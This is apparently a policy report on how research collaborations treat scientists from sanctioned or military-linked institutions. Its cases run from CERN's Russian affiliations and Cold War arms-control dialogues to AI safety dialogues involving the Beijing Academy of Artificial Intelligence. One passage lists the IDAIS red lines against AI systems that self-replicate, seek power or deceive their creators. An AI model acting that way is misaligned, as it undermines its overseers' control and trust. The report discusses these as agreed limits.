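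- The journals received the full affiliations in a form that they did not publish.
- The papers no longer thanked Russian and Belarusian funding agencies.
- On request, an experiment's management would issue a certificate confirming what an institute or agency had contributed.

This changed very little except what readers saw. The authors kept their jobs at the same institutes and worked on the same data. Their institutes went on paying, and could still use a certificate to prove to their own ministries that they had contributed. Readers could guess the country from the footnote, since everyone else had a named institute.

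The arrangement did let Ukrainians sign without putting their names next to an institution that supported the war. It also let Russian physicists keep the authorship they had earned, which matters to a doctoral student looking for her first job.

An anonymous Russian scientist wrote in the dossier that the collaborations had put him and his colleagues in "a special cage" while still demanding the same authorship fees and service work. Some of them refused to sign papers on these terms. Ellis had argued for listing every author with an ORCID identifier and no affiliation, so that readers could click through to whatever each author wanted to show.

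Belle II is a physics experiment in Japan with about 1,000 members from 26 countries. In June 2022 it announced that it would drop all institutions from its papers because some members could not appear alongside Russian institutes, Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship* reports. It also planned to stop crediting national funders. It later adopted an acknowledgement of those who had supported the building of the detector, and warned readers not to take this as endorsing any statement by an institute, funder or government.

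Belle II's version is fairer to the Russians because nobody can pick them out by a footnote. It has a bigger downside for everyone else, since universities and funding agencies like to see their names on papers and use them to justify their budgets. The LHC experiments have many more institutes to satisfy, which may be why they chose to hide only some institutes' names.

Neither arrangement would have been possible at DESY, the particle physics laboratory in Hamburg. According to Van Mechelen, DESY banned joint papers with scientists at Russian institutes and refused to let them visit or attend its conferences. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) reports that DESY also forbade its own scientists to take part in conferences attended by people from sanctioned institutions. DESY would still have turned away a physicist from Moscow who offered to come without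 a title and at his own expense, because it excluded people based on where they worked.

### What happened when the agreements ended

The footnote depended on agreements that were about to expire. In December 2023 CERN's council, made up of government representatives, decided not to renew them. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

CERN said that its measures applied to institutions and not to individuals. The anonymous Russian scientist called this "hypocrisy", and the practical consequences support part of his complaint. A physicist needed a connection to CERN through a participating institute to get a computing account, access to data and, if she lived near Geneva, a visa. When CERN ended its relationship with the institute, she lost these things even though nobody had accused her of anything, and regardless of her opinion of the war.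 Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that hundreds of Russian physicists working with CERN had signed an open letter against the invasion in its first days.

CERN tried to help individual scientists. Its research director, Joachim Mnich, told Physics Today that the laboratory had identified a few dozen who couldn't or didn't want to return to Russia, some because they had signed statements against the government. It also gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator and experiments. About 90 found new affiliations in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN promised those who left that their names would appear on papers for another year, as it does for anyone who leaves. About 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to their data for a year to finish their theses.

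The 90 stayed because they changed employers. CERN didn't accept them as individuals while they still worked for a Russian institute. The anonymous scientist had asked for this to be allowed, through a temporary status of "association without institutions". T-invariant's *Political particle accelerator* (2024) describes a similar idea, a neutral "international laboratory" of particle physics that Russians could list as their affiliation. CERN does not seem to have adopted either proposal.

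CERN made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, an international organisation with 16 member countries, and kept its separate agreement with the institute. Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists belonged to JINR. They could continue their existing work, but the institute could not start new joint projects or send new people. A physicist with a JINR contract could therefore continue while one without it could not, even if both came from the same town and had the same nationality, opinions and specialism.

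Critics of the exception told Physics Today that Russia supplies nearly 80 percent of JINR's budget and 93 percent of its employees. CERN gave more weight to JINR's legal status as an international body.

The change is visible in the author lists of LHCb, one of the LHC experiments. In *$B$-jet fragmentation with $B^{\pm} \to J/\psi K^{\pm}$ decays* (2026), published in March, the footnote had become "an institute formerly covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Between N and Z alone, 22 authors had this footnote. None of them is listed in that range in *First observation of the Cabibbo-suppressed decay $B^+_c \to J/\psi D^{\ast+}$* (2026), released in November. Most likely their extra year of authorship had run out, and the change appeared late because experiments draw up author lists well before publication.

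In defence of cooperation, *A Science4Peace initiative* (2024) had instead called for ways to let "individual scientists" continue fundamental research through international organisations such as CERN and JINR. But experiments on this scale depend on money, equipment and staff that institutes commit years ahead, and an individual can't commit to providing a share of a detector. Individual participation is therefore much easier to arrange for a two-day workshop than for a ten-year collaboration.

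### Boycotting institutions but not individuals

The Palestinian Campaign for the Academic and Cultural Boycott of Israel (PACBI), founded in 2004, also claims to separate individuals from their institutions. It asks academics abroad to stop cooperating with Israeli universities, which it accuses of complicity in the occupation and in violations of Palestinian rights. In its published guidelines, it rejects boycotts of individuals because of their citizenship, religion or opinions, and says that working for an Israeli university is not by itself grounds for a boycott.

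On this view, a chemist from Tel Aviv University can submit a paper to a British journal, review for it and speak at a conference in London. The boycott does apply to joint degree programmes, conferences that an Israeli university sponsors, and a rector or president who comes to represent the university. The guidelines also allow the chemist's university to pay her fare, as long as the money doesn't oblige her to serve the state's interests or oblige the organisers to acknowledge the funding. The guidelines deal with representation, affiliation and payment more explicitly than most scientific bodies do.

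Defenders of the boycott argue that academic freedom protects what a scholar may study and say, but not a right to institutional partnerships. They accept that an Israeli academic may lose a joint grant, but see this as a side effect of putting pressure on her university. They also point out that Palestinian academics live with closed roads, refused permits and damaged campuses, and that critics of the boycott rarely worry as much about Palestinian academics' freedom.

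Critics reply that most academic work goes through institutions, so boycotting them harms individuals anyway. The chemist can't accept a joint grant without her university's signature, and her doctoral student can't use an exchange programme that has ended. People who apply the boycott may also go further than the guidelines. In 2002, before PACBI existed, Mona Baker, an editor of translation journals in Manchester, removed two Israeli scholars from her journals' boards because of their affiliations and said she was boycotting institutions. One of them, Miriam Shlesinger, had chaired the Israeli section of Amnesty International.

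In 2018 John Cheney-Lippold, a professor at the University of Michigan, cited the academic boycott of Israel when he withdrew his offer to write a recommendation for a student who wanted to spend a semester in Tel Aviv. The student didn't work for an Israeli university and had no influence over one.

The American Association of University Professors opposed academic boycotts for nearly two decades. In 2024 it accepted that they can be legitimate if they impose no political or religious test on individual scholars and target institutions that themselves violate academic freedom.

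The critics are right about the harm to scientists, such as the physicists who lost their access to CERN. But the distinction still matters to the person affected. Under PACBI's guidelines the chemist can publish, review and travel under her own name, whereas Baker's decision left her two colleagues no option except to leave their universities. A host who claims to exclude only an institution should be able to say what the institution's employees can still do.

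### The arrangements compared

"Not addressed" means that the arrangement itself has no rule on the matter.

| Arrangement | Whom the person represents | Affiliation shown | Who pays | Who gives permission | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Only themselves | Printed in the 2002 participant list | Governments, foundations, national groups and donors | Not addressed | Mostly off the record, but meant to reach governments |
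| UN panel on AI | Only themselves | Usually shown; at most two members per affiliation | Public voluntary contributions can cover travel; members declare their interests | States may nominate; the General Assembly appoints | Public annual report |
| "For identification only" on statements | Only themselves | Shown, with a disclaimer | Not addressed | Not addressed | Public statement |
| IUPAP affiliation | Not addressed | IUPAP in place of the employer | Not addressed; Russian authorities who paid rejected it | Not addressed | Not addressed |
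| LHC papers from 2023 | Not addressed | A common footnote for Russian and Belarusian institutes | Institutes still paid, but their funders got no public credit | Not addressed | Papers public; access to data depended on the institute |
| Belle II papers | Not addressed | None for any author | Credit for earlier support, with a disclaimer | Not addressed | Papers public |
| PACBI boycott | Official representatives are boycotted | Not a reason for a boycott by itself | University may pay, if it attaches no political conditions | Not addressed | Not addressed |

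## How have arms control dialogues dealt with scientists from weapons laboratories?

On 30 June 1997 the US government put China's nuclear weapons laboratory on the Entity List. American scientists had been discussing arms control with people from that laboratory since 1988, and continued after the listing. These meetings are the closest precedent for an AI safety dialogue whose organizers want to invite guests from a listed institution. In one way they were a harder case than the Boston workshop, because the guests' employer existed to design weapons.

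The laboratory is the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP). The Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, named more than a dozen of CAEP's units in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997). One was the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing, which does the theoretical work on warheads. The entry, like Beihang's, covers all items subject to the EAR. The agency still maintained the entry in May 2001, when it added another name for one of CAEP's institutes (Federal Register, 2001).

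The American host was the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1980 to talk to Soviet scientists. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* describes CISAC's Chinese partner on nuclear questions as "the nuclear weapons establishment". The page lists the dialogue as in progress but gives no date for the last meeting.

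### Who invited whom

Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, chaired CISAC in 1988. He was also advising the Chinese government on a particle collider in Beijing, so he had something to offer. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) reports that when he first proposed arms control talks, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that a civilian body was the wrong partner. The presidents of the two academies eventually arranged a meeting for May 1988.

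Panofsky did not learn who might attend until after he arrived in Beijing, and in his diary he called it "a somewhat frightening list." About 30 people came, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Hu Side, a leader of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM). Panofsky had brought one American undergraduate to take notes.

The future of the talks depended on Zhu Guangya, a senior official in charge of the weapons complex, who had stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who had known Zhu since their student days, arranged a lunch for him and Panofsky. Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. That October, six Chinese specialists met a CISAC delegation for two days.

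The Americans therefore asked for a conversation, and the Chinese state chose who would take part. The meeting would probably not have happened if the host had insisted on choosing every guest by name.

### In what capacity they came

CISAC was a private committee funded by foundations and the academy. It kept US officials fully informed, and the State Department briefed the delegation before the October trip. Several members had direct experience of weapons work. Michael May, for example, was a senior manager at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, and its former director.

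The Chinese scientists worried about their own status. At the May meeting, one pointed out that they would not be speaking as independent scientists if they took government money for the talks. Panofsky replied that he knew China had no equivalent of his academy, but that the talks would be worth having anyway.

In 1991 the Chinese side set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control as a counterpart to CISAC, with Zhu as chairman. The defence science commission where Zhu worked sponsored the group at first, and a nominally nongovernmental peace association later took over. All its members were government employees.

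Hu Side said years later that he and his colleagues reported to Zhu every night during the October 1988 meeting, and that Zhu suggested what questions to ask and what opinions to express. Panofsky, who didn't know this, sat next to Zhu at the closing banquet, offered him a summary of the talks, and noted in his diary that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

The Chinese participants could hardly claim to be speaking only for themselves, but their closeness to the government also made them informative. In May one of them said that China would prefer a quota on nuclear tests to a complete ban. When Panofsky mentioned this at the US embassy, the ambassador and his staff had never heard of the idea. They would have had less reason to care about it if it had come from an independent physicist.

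The talks were also lopsided. Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine in front of his hosts, while none of the Chinese scientists openly questioned their own government's policy.

### What they discussed and what they published

The two sides discussed test bans, weapons in space, cuts in the superpowers' arsenals and the reprocessing of nuclear fuel. CISAC's practice was to meet in private and issue no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. Wang doesn't mention a written list of forbidden topics.

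The scientists could not keep weapons design, the obvious subject to avoid, completely out of their discussions. In October 1988, Hu had to say something about how warheads work to argue that a treaty limiting tests to 10 kilotons would have little military meaning. He said the main difficulty lies in the "primary", the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, which usually yields less than 10 kilotons.

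Wang says only that CISAC eased its problems with export rules by acting privately while keeping the government informed. CISAC does not seem to have published anything like IEEE's rules for Huawei employees. It probably needed them less, because discussions of treaties involve little technology and the Americans who had designed weapons were already bound by stricter law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, and people with security clearances learn early what they can't discuss.

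The National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), the main joint publication, came out 11 years after the listing. It defines about 1,000 terms and draws on 20 years of discussions between the two groups. An American and a Chinese press published it together. Because the glossary was meant for the public from the start, an author could send drafts to colleagues in Beijing with little risk under the EAR.

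Other American hosts also met scientists from CAEP and published their affiliation. CSIS (2006), a Washington think tank, listed Hu Side as the laboratory's former president, and so did Pacific Forum CSIS's *The Seventh China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2013). The Carnegie Endowment introduced Sun Xiangli, a contributor to a book on Chinese nuclear thinking, as the head of arms control research at a CAEP centre. These scientists were invited because of their institute, whereas physicists at CERN later hid their Russian colleagues' institutes in a footnote.

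Some hosts worked with institutions as well as individual scientists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, drew up the agenda for a 2013 conference in Hangzhou with IAPCM itself, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today*. The meeting was part of a "Track 1.5" series, which officials attended alongside unofficial experts. Its Chinese organisers were think tanks affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and the foreign ministry, according to Santoro's *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022).

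A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on semi-official nuclear dialogues with China, according to CGSR (2020), a research centre at Livermore. The agency stopped funding them in 2019 because fewer Chinese participants were attending and Beijing wouldn't agree to official talks. CGSR does not mention the Entity List as a reason.

### When the laboratories themselves were partners

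In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories also tried to work with CAEP directly. The fullest account is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), which traces the contacts back to visits in the late 1970s. Hecker has a reputation to defend because he directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997.

A scientist's private visit can still serve official purposes. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, went to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982, three years after leaving the laboratory. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples. He gave the samples to Los Alamos, which wanted to know how the ground there carries seismic waves. He also relayed a Chinese request for technology that prevents the unauthorised use of a warhead, but the US government refused.

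By 1994 Hecker wanted more regular contact. Yang Fujia, a Fudan University physicist who had arranged most of the visits, told him that he could deal directly with Hu Side, by then CAEP's director, if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the defence science commission if he came as an official. Yang said there could be "no mixing" of the two. CAEP's director could approve foreign visits himself as long as no foreign officials were involved. Who had to give permission therefore depended on whether the visitor came as a scientist or an official, even when the visitor ran a US government laboratory.

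*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) reports that in July 1994 Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, to establish scientific contacts with China. A group from six government bodies then oversaw the work and limited it to subjects such as export control, verification and the protection of nuclear materials. Hecker complains that because of this oversight he lost his ties to weapons scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), who were mainly interested in basic science.

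Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. The American laboratories provided sensors, computers and software for it. The demonstration took place at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute that was not in the 1997 listing.

The listing came during these dialogues and did not stop them. The same rule put Russia's two main weapons laboratories on the Entity List, although Los Alamos was working with them to secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. The US government evidently saw no contradiction in restricting what Americans could ship to a laboratory while sending its own scientists there.

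### Why the laboratory programme ended

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox took up the matter in 1998 and concluded that China had stolen designs for the most modern US weapons. The New York Times reported in March 1999 on a suspected breach at Los Alamos, and days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

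The Cox committee also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper control. A rebuttal, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, says that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Its writers were defending the programme, but Hecker's complaints about six supervising agencies support their claim, since he would have preferred fewer.

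The programme is also an unlikely source of the leak because the informant came forward in 1995, before the first joint workshop. Earlier visits to Los Alamos could in principle have contributed, though.

American officials and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he supported resuming contact. But the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter from a senior American official saying that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial.

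The demand was partly personal. Hu said the accusations had damaged his and the general's reputations in China, where many people now believed that the country's celebrated bomb designers had copied American work. Work with Chinese civilian institutes resumed, but CAEP mostly did not take part.

CAEP's scientists meanwhile kept meeting CISAC and academics such as John Lewis of Stanford University. Retiring from Los Alamos and joining Stanford in 2005 allowed Hecker to organise meetings with Hu's colleagues again, outside the official framework. From 2014, Stanford used its centre at Peking University to hold workshops on nuclear terrorism and on tracing nuclear material to its source. Most of the Chinese analysts came from IAPCM, which the 1997 rule had listed by name. Experts from Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, also took part.

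Hecker knew the same secrets in 2006 as in 2004, but Stanford could invite people without either government having to declare that it approved of the other's laboratory. An institutional partnership needed that approval, which made it vulnerable to political attacks and wounded pride.

### Soviet delegates at Pugwash

Soviet scientists attended the Pugwash Conferences from the first one in 1957, but their independence was in question. The rule was that everyone came as a private individual, but the Soviet Academy of Sciences organised the Soviet delegations and the Communist Party leadership approved them. The first delegation included the academy's chief scientific secretary, Alexander Topchiev. Delegates reported to the authorities when they got home.

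The Soviet government could also keep scientists out of these dialogues. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. He was better qualified than almost anyone to discuss nuclear weapons with Americans, but the government did not let him travel abroad until 1988.

Western scientists' technical judgments could also be predicted from their governments' positions. In 1959, Panofsky led the American side in official technical talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests in space. He recalled that whenever the experts disagreed, the Soviets thought verification would be easier than the Americans did, and each side's view was the one its government preferred.

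Missile defence is the test case for whether these dialogues influenced policy. Soviet leaders long held that arms control should limit only offensive weapons. American scientists argued that defences drive the other side to build more missiles, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Panofsky credited a group led by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, which had met Soviet scientists privately, with helping to change the Soviet position. He was trying to persuade Chinese scientists to start a similar dialogue at the time, so he had a reason to give the group generous credit. The Soviets also had practical reasons to agree to the treaty, including the cost of competing with an American system.

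The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied these contacts in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). According to Wang's summary, he found that scientists' organisations were influential in the 1980s, especially when conditions at home and abroad were favourable. Evangelista attributes this partly to the Soviet system, in which outsiders struggled to reach the leadership, but those who did could see their ideas become policy quickly.

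Conditions became favourable after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had access to Gorbachev, helped an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. This showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on its own territory. Velikhov could arrange it because the leadership trusted him. A truly independent Soviet delegate would probably have been less useful, although the label "private individual" would have described him more accurately.

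### What the contacts achieved

The glossary is the easiest result to trace. The National Academies say that it led to an official glossary, which the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom presented to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2015. That is a modest result, but diplomats who translate "deterrence" differently can misunderstand each other for years.

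The dialogues' influence on Chinese policy is harder to check, partly because most of the relevant Chinese archives are closed. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Panofsky believed that CISAC had probably helped by persuading Chinese scientists to give up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasting canals. He Zuoxiu, one of the scientists he had argued with, did change his mind, but insisted that this was because of the pollution and not because of Panofsky.

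Zhu also used the period to make arms control a profession in China, expanding its staff and having students trained in its physics. Du Xiangwan, one of the six Chinese participants in October 1988, later became deputy head of CAEP. Hecker partly credits him for the two countries' joint work before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, which improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities.

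According to Hecker's summary of a 2020 review, the semi-official dialogues improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine but produced no lasting change in policy.

Most of the alleged harm concerns espionage. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and had probably used it to inform its own designs. According to Hecker, the panel did not blame the exchanges and asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their benefits. None of these accounts traces a stolen secret to a CISAC meeting.

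The meetings may still have helped China's weapons programme in ways that no export rule covers. Zhu and his colleagues wanted to know early which treaties were coming. When Washington moved towards a complete test ban in 1992, they persuaded their government to speed up its remaining tests, which China used to develop smaller warheads. Their contact with well-connected Americans since 1988 may have helped them anticipate the ban, though they could also have followed American politics in the newspapers. One of the tests took place in October 1994, while Hu was showing Hecker's delegation around Mianyang, but Hecker did not know about it at the time.

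Hecker adds that the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories work than in particular weapons data. They wanted to see how the laboratories recruit people, check computer codes against experiments and combine basic research with weapons work. CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Hecker offers this interest as evidence against the claim of large-scale theft. A sceptic could answer that learning how the laboratories work was the most valuable thing CAEP gained.

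### What carries over to AI

CISAC's members could usually tell which information was secret because the government had classified it. AI researchers have no such guide, since a company may publish a training method one year and keep the next version secret for commercial reasons. A technique that makes a model more obedient may also make it a better product.

Hu's remark about the 10-kiloton limit has a close parallel in AI safety dialogues. Suppose the participants discuss a rule that would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. An engineer who thinks the threshold is useless may want to explain that her company gets the same results with far less. She can make that argument only by hinting at how the company does it, and she lacks a security officer's training in what not to reveal.

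CISAC has a second Chinese dialogue, in a field closer to AI. The National Academies list it as a dialogue with "cyber military institutes" on cyber security, military applications and crisis management. Software has the same problem of open and secret knowledge, so this dialogue may be a better model for AI than the nuclear one, although the National Academies say little about how it works.

Some practices from the nuclear dialogues transfer easily. A private host can tell its government about a meeting without acting for it. It can also print a guest's real employer and assume that he will report home. It should expect to meet the same people for years. May was not surprised that the Chinese spoke in general terms in October 1988, because in his experience detailed discussions came only after a few meetings. The physicist Hui Zhang called in 2014 for the laboratory exchanges to resume,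 and he too suggested starting with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

A glossary would be a sensible first project for an AI dialogue too. American and Chinese researchers could agree on what "loss of control" or "dangerous capability" means in both languages without explaining how anyone's model works.

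## Which AI safety dialogues include people from listed or military-linked institutions?

On 25 March 2025, BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on the Entity List. BAAI, founded in 2018, is a research institute that trains large AI models and has released about 200 of them for anyone to download. A year before the listing, it co-hosted a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on limits for AI development. Organisers of AI safety talks now faced a problem similar to the one CISAC had with China's nuclear weapons laboratory. Nobody disputed what that laboratory did, but BAAI says its listing has no factual basis.

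### The listing and the reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains its decision in two sentences of *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It accuses BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company, of acquiring or trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. It adds that "these entities" have developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. BIS doesn't say which of the two made the models and which the chips, and it names no military customer and gives no evidence. The two seem to be close, since their addresses are on the same floor of a Beijing building.

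The accusation is looser in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The release groups BAAI with 11 other organisations that develop advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex".

A committee of several US departments decides which organisations are listed. It can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department could keep BAAI on the list even if all the others came to believe its denial.

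BAAI said it was shocked and asked Washington to withdraw a "wrong decision without any factual basis" (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025). It called itself a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" (quoted in Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*). It also said that its research is publicly accessible and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025).

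The reply's claim that BAAI is "non-governmental" is hard to reconcile with *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which describes it as a government-backed research centre. Openness does not answer the charge, because an army can download an open model as easily as anyone else, and an institute can publish most of its work while doing some for the military. BAAI's part in safety dialogues does not answer it either, since China's nuclear weapons scientists also attended dialogues for years. But openness does help BAAI's American colleagues, who can still study its published models and papers and discuss them with the people who wrote them.

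### BAAI's part in the dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings of senior scientists. Each meeting produces a public statement. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, began as a project of FAR.AI, a Californian research non-profit.

The Safe AI Forum held the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 in partnership with BAAI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the first day the participants discussed research and regulation and agreed on a list of "red lines". Under these, developers should not build AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or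 carry out cyberattacks. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and BAAI's government backing presumably helped with that.

The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 signatories to the red lines. Three signed with BAAI titles: HongJiang Zhang as founding chairman, Huang Tiejun as chairman and Wang Zhongyuan as director. The red lines don't rule out military AI in general, so BAAI's leaders could have signed them in good faith even if everything BIS alleges is true.

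According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference that June responded enthusiastically when the physicist Max Tegmark brought up a Chinese AI safety institute. Singapore also worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (October 2024), Elmgren and Guest listed the five Chinese organisations they thought most promising as partners for foreign AI safety institutes. They credited three, including BAAI, with all the main functions of such an institute: technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation.

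The US government restricted one of the Chinese institutes that foreign safety researchers knew best. According to The Wire China (2025), the listing would probably make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks.

### Who counts as affiliated

An organiser who wants to count the people from BAAI who have attended her dialogue must first decide whether to include HongJiang Zhang. "Founding chairman" describes a post he used to hold, and Huang held it by the time of the Beijing meeting. Governments have written several rules on affiliation for their own purposes, and her count would depend on which one she used.

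BIS's licence requirement depends on current employment, so it does not apply to Zhang unless he still works at BAAI. IEEE's 2019 definition was broader because it included people who received funding directly from a listed party.

Since May 2024, Canada's federal funding agencies have refused grant applications for work that advances a sensitive technology, including AI, if anyone on the project is affiliated with one of about 100 named research organisations in China, Russia and Iran, or receives money or in-kind support from one. Beihang is on the list. The rule covers only current ties of people doing the funded work, so a researcher who gives up a visiting post at Beihang can apply, and an old joint paper with a Beihang professor should not count against an applicant.

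The strictest of these rules on past ties is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student and exchange visas if they have ever worked, studied or done research at an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Current funding from such an organisation also disqualifies them. The State Department has not published a list of these organisations. The proclamation sets no time limit, so a 40-year-old who took her first degree at one of them is still affected.

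Unlike the Entity List, the proclamation mostly affects students and junior researchers. A professor who comes to Boston for a two-day workshop would normally use a business visa, which the proclamation doesn't cover. The Beihang professor might therefore enter the country without trouble, while his doctoral student could not come for a year of research.

None of these rules treats a joint paper as an affiliation. The SAFE Research Act, a 2025 bill in the US House of Representatives, came closer. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated, including as co-authors, with people at institutions tied to rival governments. Congress left it out of that year's defence act. Under a rule like that, the organiser would have to consider her American guests' publications as well as her Chinese guests' employers.

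| Rule | Current job | Second post | Past post | Funding | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, as BIS applies it to people | Counts | Counts if it makes him an employee | Doesn't count, but calls for checks | Not enough by itself | Don't count |
| Canada's grant rule | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts | Don't count |
| Proclamation 10043 | Counts | Counts | Counts, with no time limit | Counts if current | Count only if he did the research at or for the institution |

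Second posts cause the most trouble in practice, because senior Chinese AI scientists often hold several positions. Huang was a professor at Peking University and chairman of BAAI. An organiser could write to him at the university and print only the university on his badge, but he would still be BAAI's chairman. Tang Jie signed the IDAIS statement from Venice in September 2024 as a professor at Tsinghua University and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a company that develops large language models. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

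### How the counts change

Two series of AI safety meetings publish names with affiliations. IDAIS lists the signatories of its first four statements on its website. The Singapore government has held two larger meetings, in April 2025 and May 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) came out of the first meeting, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of the second. Both reports list their contributors.

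The table applies four tests to the affiliations printed next to the names. Each column after the third includes everyone in the column before it.

| Meeting | Names | On the Entity List at the time | On the Entity List now | Plus the Pentagon's Section 1286 and 1260H lists | Plus Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
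| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Singapore, April 2025 | Over 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Singapore, May 2026 | Over 100 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The Entity List columns cover BAAI, Zhipu and Huawei, on the assumption that all three are still listed. The Pentagon column adds Fudan University and Alibaba, which the department listed in the summer of 2026. These figures are minimums because other contributors' employers may also be listed. FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* has one or two more names for each of the first three meetings, none of them from BAAI or Zhipu.

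Tsinghua does not appear to be on the Entity List, but it is in the last column because of its documented defence work. In 2018 one of its vice-presidents, You Zheng, wrote that the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm had asked the university to build a laboratory for military AI.

By the narrowest test, no participant in any of the four IDAIS meetings came from an institution on the Entity List. By the broadest test, 23 of the 106 signatures came from people at listed or military-linked institutions.

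The figures depend on the test more than the table shows. If past posts count, the figure for the first Singapore meeting rises from one to three, adding HongJiang Zhang, whose affiliations in the report are a software company and a foundation, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who used to direct a BAAI centre on AI ethics. If past posts don't count, Zhang should not be counted at the earlier meetings, and the figure for Oxford falls to zero.

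A host could also borrow from the Pentagon's case against Alibaba and Baidu and count any affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Counting the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within that ministry, would add two people at the Shanghai meeting and two at the second Singapore meeting.

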